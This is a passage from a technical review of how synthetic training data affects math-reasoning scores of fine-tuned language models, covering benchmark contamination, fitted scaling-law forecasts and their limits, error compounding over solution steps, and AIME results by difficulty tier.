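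| Xwin-Math | LLaMA-2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | MATH | 7,500 to 480,000 | 28.9 → 52.8 | 4.0 |
| MathScale | LLaMA-2 7B | GPT-3.5 | average of ten tests | 5,000 to 2 million | 11.5 → 37.5 | 3.0 |
| Skywork-Math | LLaMA-2 7B | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 360,000 to 2.5 million | 52.1 → 72.9 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Math | LLaMA-2 7B | GPT-4 | MATH | 60,000 to 2.5 million | 15.2 → 47.7 | 6.0 |
| Skywork-Math | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 360,000 to 2.5 million | 73.9 → 83.9 | 3.6 |
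| Skywork-Math | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | MATH | 60,000 to 2.5 million | 27.8 → 51.2 | 4.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | MATH | 1 to 14 million | above 55.2 → 67.8 | below 3.3 |

Small differences between the rows mean little. Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of marking program alone can shift a MATH score by up to five points. All four groups kept the number of epochs fixed, so models given more examples also trained for longer. None tested how much of the gain came from the longer training rather than from the new examples.

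### Why GSM8K flattens first

The Xwin-Math student's GSM8K score rose by an average of 7.9 points per doubling of the training data over the first three doublings and 4.7 points per doubling over the next seven. The smaller gains reflect fewer remaining errors rather than the start of a plateau, because each doubling still removed a similar share of those errors. The error rate fell from 74.1% to 50.5% over the first three doublings, a cut of about 12% per doubling, and from 50.5% to 17.4% over the next seven, a cut of about 14% per doubling.

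That is what happens as scores approach a test's maximum. If the student model had kept gaining 4.7 points per doubling on GSM8K, it would have passed 100% after four more doublings. On MATH, it could have kept its old rate for ten more doublings without passing 100%.

The Skywork-Math results fit the same explanation. Between 360,000 and 2.5 million examples, LLaMA-2 gained 7.4 points per doubling on GsM8K, while Mistral gained 3.6 on the same data. But Mistral started 22 points higher, and each doubling removed a similar share of the remaining errors, 18% for LLaMA-2 and 16% for Mistral.

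### Questions modelled on the test

The training and test questions in MATH come from the same contests, and those in GSM8K come from the same writing project. A synthetic question modelled on a training question can therefore closely resemble a test question, and a developer who generates millions of them will cover more and more of the test. Some of the rise in score then comes from the model's growing familiarity with the test's kinds of problem, which would help less on other kinds.

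Some generated questions are paraphrases of test questions. For example, one MATH test problem is to count the ways six people can sit around a table if Fred and Gwen insist on sitting opposite each other. The question generator for OpenMathInstruct-2 produced the same problem with Alice and Bob. Toshniwal and colleagues used a language model to look for such paraphrases and removed about 50,000 of 569,000 new questions. A filter that searches for matching word sequences would miss many of them.

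Zeng and colleagues filtered out examples that shared a run of 30 words or symbols with a test question. When they tightened the filter to runs of 10, it removed another 60,000 examples, less than 3% of the data. MATH scores fell by 8 points for LLaMA-2 and Mistral and by 12 for DeepSeekMath. LLaMA-2 then scored 37.5%, about the same as with 1 million examples under the looser filter.

Their explanation is that the strict filter removes harmless questions, such as any that begin with "Let x and y be nonzero real numbers such that", and with them whole types of problem. Two of the three students also learned less from the removed examples alone than from 60,000 random ones, which would be surprising if the removed examples were copied test questions. But even if this explanation is right, a large part of the score depends on a small set of examples worded like the test, so the gain from the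 last million examples may overstate how much the models improved at math.

Models with similar scores on a standard test can differ much more on other exams. MetaMath-7B, a LLaMA-2 model trained on 395,000 variations of GSM8K and MATH questions, scored 66.2% on GSM8K, close to the MathScale student's 66.3%. But on 508 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, which neither dataset used as seeds, MetaMath-7B scored 5.9% and the MathScale student scored 19.6%. MathScale used broader seeds, but it also had five times as many examples, so the seeds may not explain the whole gap.

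Li and colleagues kept the size fixed and found something similar. They gave 70-billion-parameter students a 33-problem Hungarian high-school exam. A student trained on 480,000 GSM8K-style examples scored 22%, one trained on as many MATH-style examples scored 59%, and one trained on an equal mixture scored 65%, close to GPT-4's 68%. They conclude that their models did not significantly overfit to the standard tests. That seems fair for the mixture, but the GSM8K-style examples clearly taught a narrow skill.

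Within that narrow range, the skill is mostly real. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these than on GSM8K, but the strongest showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, besides any direct leaks, some developers had trained on data similar to the test. An 8-point drop seriously distorts a comparison between two models, but it is small next to the 33 points that LLaMA-2 7B gained from Xwin-Math.

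Skills also carry over from harder problems to easier ones. Zeng and colleagues used no GSM8K questions as seeds, yet Mistral still scored 83.9% on that test after training on their data. It scored 89.2% when trained on Xwin-Math's GSM8K-style examples, a dataset less than half the size.

### Why later experiments moved to competition problems

The best models reported more than 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. Scores on MATH approached the ceiling soon afterward, leaving little room for more data to raise them. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025) starts from small models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 78.2% on MATH500 before any further training. That was ten points more than the 8-billion-parameter student had scored on the full MATH test after training on 14 million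 short solutions. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.9%, and a 14-billion-parameter version scored 91.2%.

Scores on competition problems were still low. After training on 14 million examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on MATH but 22.0% on Omni-MATH, a set of about 4,400 competition problems, and it solved 3 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. In 2025, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* varied its mathematical data from 18,000 to 1.2 million examples and plotted the results on AIME.

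## Can a fitted formula predict where the curve will flatten?

A fitted formula can probably forecast scores a doubling or two beyond the data, but it predicts poorly where a curve will flatten if the flattening hasn't begun. In the main attempt for synthetic instruction data, Qin and colleagues trained student models on up to 7.4 million math examples and calculated that gains would fade near 300 billion tokens, though their largest dataset had only 4.5 billion. Their formula also predicts that a 3-billion-parameter student will eventually overtake an 8-billion-parameter one, which is a good reason to distrust it.

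### From the ordinary power law to the rectified one

Researchers often describe the pre-training loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of data as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \hat{E}$$

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. Ê would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. When a developer fine-tunes a single student, N never changes, so the first term is a constant and merges with Ê into a single number, E:

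$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

This is the ordinary power law. B sets the amount of removable error, and β sets how fast that error shrinks as the data grows. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the removable error.

For fine-tuning, the trouble is at the small end. As D approaches zero, B/Dᵝ grows without limit, as if the student had started out knowing nothing. A real base model has a finite error before it sees its first example. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fixed this by adding one term to the denominator:

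$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The pre-learned data size, Dₗ, represents how much fine-tuning data the student's pre-training is equivalent to. With no fine-tuning data, the formula gives B/Dₗ + E, the base model's starting error. While Dᵝ is small compared with Dₗ, new examples hardly change the denominator, so the error falls slowly. Once Dᵝ is much larger than Dₗ, Dₗ has little effect and the formula approaches the ordinary scaling law.

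E is the error that more data cannot remove. It depends partly on the test, but by the derivation above it also includes the error caused by the student's limited size. Any mistake the teacher keeps making would add to E too.

Lin and colleagues wanted a better formula so that they could pick the best base model for a task without fine-tuning every candidate on all the data. They fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on translation, summarization and instruction-following data. Dataset sizes ran from 200 examples to 1.6 million, doubling each time. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, the loss fell slowly at first and then faster, before settling into a nearly straight line. The ordinary law cannot produce that shape because, as they prove, its curve on such a plot can only get flatter. They also tested a version with an extra exponent, (B/Dᵝ + E)ᵅ, which has four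 adjustable numbers like the rectified law. Its average error was still 0.036 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.007 for the rectified law.

The slow start resembles the MATH results for Xwin-Math, where the gain per doubling also rose as the data grew. Under the rectified law, score plotted against the logarithm of dataset size forms an S-curve. The curve is steepest where Dᵝ equals Dₗ, when half of the removable error is gone. Near that point, growth looks log-linear.

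### Six points and one test

Lin and colleagues fitted their formula to loss. Qin and colleagues fitted it to the error rate on MATH, using data from SynthLLM, their system for turning web documents into questions and answers. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on six subsets, doubling in size from 100,000 to 3.2 million examples, and on the full 7.4 million. For the 3B and 8B models, they used the result from the full dataset to test the forecast, which left at most six points for fitting the formula's four parameters.

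The ordinary power law fit the 3B student poorly, missing both the shape of the fitted points and the held-out point. Qin and colleagues suspect that the base models had already learned some mathematics in pre-training, which Dₗ is meant to capture. The rectified law followed the points much better. Its β was 0.34 for the 1B student and the same higher value for the other two, so the smallest student improved more slowly with more data.

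For the held-out point, Qin and colleagues report that the curves accurately forecast accuracies of 60.0% for the 3B student and 71.3% for the 8B. Those are also the measured scores, to the decimal, so it is unclear how large the miss was. Their forecasts for larger datasets allow a rough check. With D in billions of tokens, these two formulas reproduce every one of those forecasts to within about 0.1 point:

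$$\text{3B error (\%)} = \frac{96}{1.3 + D^{0.51}} + 14.2 \qquad\qquad \text{8B error (\%)} = \frac{42}{0.75 + D^{0.51}} + 16.2$$

At 4.5 billion tokens, the fitted formulas predict accuracies of 58% and 69%, both about two points too low. Either the forecasts missed by roughly that much, or the two sets of figures count tokens differently. A two-point miss would still be respectable, since the student models gained more than five points between 3.2 and 7.4 million examples, but the forecast extends over only 1.2 doublings of the data.

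### The plateau at 300 billion tokens

Qin and colleagues then extended the curves much further. The first row below shows the measured scores, and the other rows show their forecasts. The example counts assume 608 tokens per example, the average in their full dataset.

| Tokens | Examples | Multiple of the largest dataset | 3B, MATH accuracy | 8B, MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 7.4 million | 1 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
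| 10 billion | 16 million | 2.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| 50 billion | 82 million | 11 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| 250 billion | 410 million | 56 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| 300 billion | 490 million | 67 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 billion | 220 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| 4 trillion | 6.6 billion | 890 | 84.4 | 83.2 |

They conclude that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens, and that the 8B student gets close to its best score at 1 trillion tokens and the 3B student at 4 trillion. Nobody trained a student on anything close to 300 billion tokens of this data. The body of their paper presents the figures as projections, but the abstract lists them as findings. Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM*, a summary for general readers, also presents the levelling off "at 300 billion tokens" as a result of extensive testing.

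If the forecasts are right, gains shrink smoothly, with no sudden change at 300 billion tokens. The 8B student's forecast gain per doubling is 2.3 points between 10 and 50 billion tokens, 1.2 between 50 and 250 billion, and 0.6 between 300 billion and 1 trillion. Where the "plateau" starts therefore depends on how small a gain one decides to ignore.

The measured scores show no plateau. From 3.2 to 7.4 million examples, the 8B student went from 66.1% to 71.3%, or 4.3 points per doubling, and the 3B student gained 4.7 points per doubling. Growth must slow at some point, because at this rate the 8B student would reach 100% in fewer than seven more doublings, but the data contains little information about where.

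The forecast also assumes that the questions would not become more repetitive as the dataset grew to 490 million examples. Qin and colleagues started from about 520,000 documents, so each would have to supply about 940 questions. In a smaller experiment, scores were still improving at 150 questions per document, the most they tried, but that is well short of 940. If the questions began to repeat, the real curve would flatten earlier than the formula predicts.

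### A small student that overtakes a large one

The last two rows of the forecasts are strange because they put the smaller model ahead. The 8B student leads by 11 points at 4.5 billion tokens, but the 3B student is forecast to lead by half a point at 1 trillion and by 84.4% to 83.2% at 4 trillion. In the reconstructed formulas, the 3B student levels off at about 86% and the 8B at about 84%.

This conflicts with the formula's derivation. E includes the term A/Nᵅ, which shrinks as the model grows, so the 8B student should have the lower floor. A crossing is possible in principle because the two base models differ in more than size, but a much more likely explanation is that at least one estimate of E is wrong. An error of two points would be enough to produce the crossing.

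An error in E could also partly explain the finding that larger models need less data to reach their best performance. If the estimated floor for the 8B student is too high, its fitted curve will flatten too early, and the model will seem close to its best performance at 1 trillion tokens when it isn't.

E is hard to estimate here because neither student got near its supposed floor. At the largest dataset, the reconstructed 8B curve is still 14 points above it and the 3B curve 28 points above. The fit therefore has to infer the floor from a slight bend in the curve, and a lower floor combined with a smaller β gives almost the same bend. For example, this formula for the 8B student has no floor at all:

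$$\text{8B error (\%)} = \frac{72.5}{0.80 + D^{0.30}}$$

Here are the accuracies from both versions:

| Examples | Tokens | Floor of 16.2% | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.06 billion | 41.4 | 41.1 |
| 800,000 | 0.5 billion | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| 7.4 million | 4.5 billion | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| 16 million | 10 billion | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| 82 million | 50 billion | 78.6 | 82.0 |
| 490 million | 300 billion | 81.6 | 88.6 |
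| 1.6 billion | 1 trillion | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| 6.6 billion | 4 trillion | 83.2 | 94.4 |

The two curves are within 0.4 points of each other at all seven dataset sizes that Qin and colleagues used. The standard error of a MATH score is about 0.7 points, so the measurements can't show which curve is right. Yet at 300 billion tokens, one curve is nearly flat and the other is still rising towards 100%. They also predict different scores for the base model before any fine-tuning (28% against 9%), but a base model doesn't reliably answer questions in the expected form, so testing it wouldn't help much in choosing between them. There is no particular reason to believe the second curve either.

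More data points don't necessarily solve this problem. In a study of pre-training, *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial dataset that two different curves fit to within 1% of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. For four published sets of real training runs, they then looked for curves that fit at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. Their estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146.

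### What would make such a forecast trustworthy?

Other work on fine-tuning uses these formulas without relying on them to predict where the curve will flatten. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), which studies a less resource-intensive way to fine-tune, fits error against compute with a floor like E. It reports ceilings close to the maximum score within the uncertainty, and bases its comparison on the slopes instead. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits an ordinary power law to validation loss and uses it to choose how much data to take from each domain, which doesn't require knowing where the curve ends.

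Lin and colleagues avoided extrapolating the full rectified law because fitting it was less stable when data was scarce. Their selection method instead drops the smallest datasets and extends a straight line through the rest. They tested this by predicting each model's final loss from 1/512 of the data. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.66 for the straight line, 0.59 for the full rectified law and 0.52 for the ordinary one. On the instruction-following data, which is the closest of the three tasks to synthetic instruction data, the rectified law's correlation was only 0.37. The rectified law fits measured losses well, but that doesn't mean it can predict losses that haven't been measured yet.

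The best evidence for a forecast is a large training run done afterwards. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, extrapolated a pre-training forecast 33-fold in compute, then trained the model and got a loss within 1.1% of the prediction. Test accuracy is usually harder to forecast than loss, but *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 points for pre-training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit. Qin and colleagues checked their forecast at 2.3 times the largest fitted dataset, then projected to 67 times the size of the full dataset and beyond. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far is too far to extrapolate.

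The smaller runs also have to be well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted pre-training curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and found that tuning the training settings mattered more than anything else. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but got an accurate one with 256, though they still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Lin and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size in their fine-tuning runs. Qin and colleagues kept the same settings at every size, so the students with the smallest datasets may have been undertrained. If so, their scores are too low, and fitting the formula to them would mix the effect of undertraining with the effect of having little data, distorting all four fitted numbers, including E.

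How well a fitted law predicts also depends on which training runs it is fitted to. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a limited budget to buy the results of past training runs, priced according to what each run had cost. The agents then fitted a law and used it to predict larger runs. They tended to buy cheap runs, and their predictions were worse than when they had all the data. Their median R² (1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average) was between 0.72 and 0.75 with all the data, but between 0.24 and 0.57 when they had to choose what to buy. Rival laws often give similar predictions for cheap runs and different ones for expensive runs, so training another ten student models on 50,000 examples would do little to show where the curve flattens.

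A smooth curve on MATH doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier pre-training experiment and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On some of the others, scores fell with scale or jumped suddenly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can cover all these shapes. It replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the histories of other models, and the network cut the average prediction error on 66 tasks from 3.56 points to 1.99.

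On hard tests, weak models score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by giving models part of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hint gets longer, even for models that fail every problem without help. They fit one S-curve to model scale and hint length together, then use it to forecast accuracy without a hint. Across grade-school math, AIME and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, this cut the median forecasting error for the largest models from 21 points to 4.3. However, they varied model size and pre-training compute, not the amount of fine-tuning data. Hints should also help more with forecasting the bottom of the S-curve than the plateau at the top.

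The simplest way to improve the claim about 300 billion tokens would be to publish a range. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the forecasts of every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one. For the 8B student, that range would have to include both 82% and 89%. Narrowing it would take a much larger experiment, because the two curves above differ by less than a point at 10 billion tokens, which is too little to measure reliably with 5,000 questions. They differ by 3.4 points at 50 billion tokens, but reaching that point would take about 82 million examples, 11 times as many as Qin and colleagues had.

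## Why do hard problems gain more slowly than easy ones?

A long solution fails if any of its steps fails, so a student model must become very reliable at single steps before its score on long problems rises much. On a few problems, the student instead fails because it never finds a workable approach. The best-known study of the question reports that accuracy on hard problems levels off near 65%, but the evidence for that figure is thin, and later student models have exceeded it.

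### One exam, sorted into four tiers

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model, on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They started with an open collection of about 94,000 traces, removed those with wrong answers, and trained separate models on 50 to 20,000 of the rest. Each model then attempted every AIME 2024 problem eight times.

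They sorted the 30 problems by how well existing models did on them. The Easy tier has 4 problems that the chat model already solved more than half the time. The Medium tier has 10 that it mostly failed but that students with about 1,000 traces mostly solved. On the 4 Extremely Hard problems, the average score across all the models was below 10%, and the Hard tier is the remaining 12. These are the scores in percent:

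| Traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely Hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
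| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

The Medium score rose by about 25 points with each doubling of the number of traces from 100 to 1,000. The Hard score rose by about 7 points per doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 traces, then dipped. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME 2025, where they left out the Easy tier because the chat model could reliably solve only one problem.

Some of the Medium tier's large gain may come from longer training. With 5 epochs and batches of 32, 100 traces give only about 16 training steps, while 1,000 traces give about 156. The student trained on 100 traces did worse than the model it started from.

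### What a thousand traces can teach

For the Medium tier, the branch of mathematics used in training hardly mattered. Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 long traces from a single branch, such as algebra, calculus or geometry, and all scored between 87% and 93%. Trace length and source mattered more. The 1,000 shortest traces and traces from Google's Gemini both gave lower scores, and fewer than 500 traces were not enough.

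A student can't learn number theory from calculus problems, so the traces probably taught the students to write at length, check their work and start again when something looks wrong. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of the students' Medium-tier solutions with R1's and rated about half "almost identical" and the rest "mostly similar", whichever branch of math the student had trained on.

The same way of working was not enough for the Hard tier, where the single-branch students scored between 18% and 37%. Choosing traces whose problems most resembled the Hard ones didn't help much either. With about 1,000 traces chosen this way, Sun and colleagues got a score of about 33%, compared with 28% for 1,000 random traces and 38.5% for 2,000 random traces.

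But the students could often solve a Hard problem on some attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, students trained on 1,000 traces solved 80% to 90% of the exam at least once. R1 solved 90% within eight attempts. On an average attempt, the students got 51% to 59% of the exam right and R1 got 79%. The Xwin-Math students were also inconsistent on easier tests, but lucky guesses are a poor explanation for the inconsistency on AIME.

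### How errors multiply

If a solution needs n steps and the student gets step i right with probability pᵢ, the chance of getting all of them right is roughly

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

When every step has the same chance p, this is pⁿ. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, at 95% they give 60%, and at 99% they give 90%. The same calculation for shorter and longer solutions:

| Success per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
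|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 41 | 11 | 1 |
| 90% | 81 | 66 | 35 | 12 |
| 95% | 90 | 81 | 60 | 36 |
| 99% | 98 | 96 | 90 | 82 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% adds 17 percentage points to accuracy on a two-step problem and 11 on a twenty-step one. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 17 points on the short problem but 70 on the long one. The formula therefore predicts that hard problems gain late, when easy problems have little left to gain, rather than that they always gain slowly.

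In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue against reading too much into flat scores on short tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138, although its score on a test of single steps would rise by only half a percentage point.

Sun and colleagues checked the product on two problems from the Hard tier. In one, triangle ABC has sides 5, 9 and 10 and is inscribed in a circle. The tangents at B and C meet at D, the line AD meets the circle again at P, and the task is to find AP. They split a coordinate solution into four subquestions and tested LIMO, S1.1 and QwQ eight times on each. LIMO and S1.1 are student models trained on about 1,000 traces or fewer, while QwQ also had large-scale reinforcement learning.

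| Subquestion | LIMO | S1.1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of A | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Centre and radius of the circle | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Coordinates of D | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Length of AP | 25.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Product of the four | 19 | 33 | 88 |
| Whole problem, observed | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |

The products are close to the observed scores, but this is only rough confirmation because each of the eight attempts is worth 12.5 points. Most of the loss comes from the last step, so this problem is hard because one step is unreliable, not because small chances of error accumulate over many steps.

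The other problem, which asks for the distance from a point inside a tetrahedron to its faces, also has one step that LIMO consistently failed. It never got the volume right in eight attempts, so the product of its step success rates is 0%, yet it solved the whole problem once. Chance could explain this, because zero out of eight is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. LIMO may also have used another method. The tetrahedron fits inside a box with sides 4, 5 and 8 and takes up a third of it, which gives the volume with hardly any calculation.

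### When steps are not independent

Using pⁿ assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, regardless of its position or what came before it. That is often false. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required reordering a sequence through a series of exact moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves. At a constant success rate per move, it would have solved 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50, but it solved 34% at 30 moves and fewer than 10% beyond 50.

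Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of numbers and asked them to keep a running total, a task that required no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake more than half the time. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

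The product in the triangle problem is still valid, because the chance of an error-free solution is always the product of each step's chance of being correct given that the earlier steps were. Sun and colleagues' subquestions supply the correct earlier results, so accuracy on them comes close to measuring those chances. It can still be misleading if a step is harder in the middle of a long trace than by itself.

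Self-correction is the bigger exception, because a model that corrects a wrong step can still reach the right answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ as only a baseline for this reason. If a student gets 90% of steps right and corrects half of its errors, its effective rate is 95%, and its success on ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. This could partly explain how 1,000 traces improved the Medium tier so much even though the student learned little mathematics from them.

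How much self-correction helps depends on which errors the student can find. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) study a simplified model of reasoning. They prove that if a solver can locate its earliest mistake, the number of attempts it needs grows only moderately with the length of the solution. Without that ability, the number can grow exponentially. A solver that notices only mistakes late in a solution gains nothing over starting afresh, because it keeps building on the same flawed early steps.

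### How solid is the 65%?

The models Sun and colleagues trained themselves scored at most 52% on the Hard tier, and the largest dataset gave 49%. The 65% figure comes from a single outside model, OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker2-32B*, which was trained on about a million examples and scored 64.6%. It is the last point on the curve, so there are no later points to show whether scores plateau there.

Among the other outside models, OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* scored 48% with 114,000 examples, and DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student scored 50% with 800,000. At face value, the Hard score stays near 50% from 5,000 examples to 800,000 and then jumps by 15 points. Differences in the data and training are a more likely cause of the jump than dataset size. OpenThinker2 was trained on extra math and code questions from the best of 26 generation methods, with a learning rate eight times that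 of Sun and colleagues and batches 16 times as large.

The Hard tier also has only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points. If the chances of solving them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is about 9 points even with eight attempts at each problem. Differences in evaluation also affect scores. Sun and colleagues measured 64% on the whole exam for DeepSeek's student, while *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports an average of 70% over 25 runs, with single runs between 60% and 80%. The difference between 64% and 70% is nearly two problems. If that whole difference came from the Hard tier, the student's score there would be about 65% instead of 50%.

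Part of the contrast between the tiers comes from how Sun and colleagues defined them, which was by model results. They put a problem in the Medium tier if student models trained on 1,000 traces usually solved it, so such models were bound to do well on that tier and badly on the Hard tier. How scores change with dataset size is more informative, because the tier definitions don't determine it.

Slow improvement would be hard to distinguish from a plateau here. On a ten-step problem, a score of 65% corresponds to 95.8% success per step, and 90% requires 98.9%, so about three quarters of the remaining step errors must be eliminated. The estimated step error of the Xwin-Math students fell by about 17% per doubling of the data. At that rate, the improvement would take between seven and eight doublings, at a little over 3 points each, and twelve problems are too few to show gains of that size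 reliably.

SFT alone can pass 65%, which looked like its ceiling in Sun and colleagues' comparison. The models above 65% there all used reinforcement learning or external tools: QwQ scored 71%, STILL-3, which can run Python, 73%, and R1 78%. A few months later, NVIDIA trained *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B* and its larger versions using only SFT, on 5 million responses from a newer version of R1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on AIME 2024, an average of 26.8 out of 30 problems. Even if it solved every problem in the other three tiers on every attempt, it must have scored at least 73% on the Hard tier. It also scored 84% on AIME 2025, so leaked 2024 problems are probably not the main explanation.

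Where a curve levels off also depends on the teacher model. In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) trained the same student on two sets of 264,000 traces for the same 50,000 problems. The student scored 71% on AIME 2024 with traces from the newer R1 and 81% with traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### Problems the teacher could not solve

On the Extremely Hard tier, by contrast, no amount of data in Sun and colleagues' runs made a visible difference. They studied three of the tier's four problems by giving R1, the teacher model, hints and simpler versions of them.

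In one problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The easy way is to group the colourings by their number of blue corners. A suitable rotation always exists with three or fewer blue corners and never with five or more. It also exists for 22 of the 70 colourings with exactly four, so the probability is 115/256.

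R1 instead counted by angle of rotation, which requires complicated corrections for overlaps, and eventually guessed 41 out of 256. When Sun and colleagues asked only about the case of four blue corners, it correctly found 22. When they told it to split the problem by the positions of the blue corners, it solved the whole problem, so it could do each step but hadn't used that approach without being told to.

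More examples from the same teacher are unlikely to fix the slow gains on hard problems. If a model almost never chooses a workable approach, it will almost never solve the problem, however reliable the other steps become. Sun and colleagues also dropped traces with wrong answers, so problems that R1 could not solve contributed nothing to the training data.

The other two problems were geometric. Even with hints, R1 could not count the rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon. On a problem about two intersecting curves, it reached 384, one short of the right answer, but rejected that number as impossible. Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness in geometry to the models' "1-D sequential architecture".

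That explanation has not held up well, because the top tier marked a limit of the models and training of early 2025, not of language models in general. NVIDIA's 32-billion-parameter student got 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right by majority vote over 64 attempts, so it solved at least two from the Extremely Hard tier. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, released in 2026, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. It processes text in sequence, as R1 does, but it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without traces from another company's model.

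## Do scores on competition problems flatten in the largest experiments?

Scores on AIME have not flattened yet. Student models trained on reasoning traces gained roughly four points for each doubling of the data up to about a million examples, and one laboratory reports substantial gains up to 35 million. However, AIME has so few problems that a plateau covering only the last doubling or two could easily go unnoticed. In the same experiments, scores on some other tests did flatten.

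### About four points per doubling

Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts 3 in stages, choosing the questions first and the teacher model last. At each stage, they used the winning choice to make datasets of 316 to 31,600 examples and trained student models on them. Scores rose with dataset size, most clearly in mathematics and code, and improvements to the recipe raised scores at every size. They therefore expected a larger dataset to help and made 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science.

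Subsets of that final dataset are a good test of how size affects scores because they all come from the same recipe. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. AMC 2023 is a 40-question contest that is easier than AIME, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | 12,000 examples | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Gain per doubling up to 100,000 | Gain per doubling after that |
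|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 41.0 | 53.3 | – | 3.4 |
| AMC 2023 | – | 86.8 | 93.5 | – | 1.9 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
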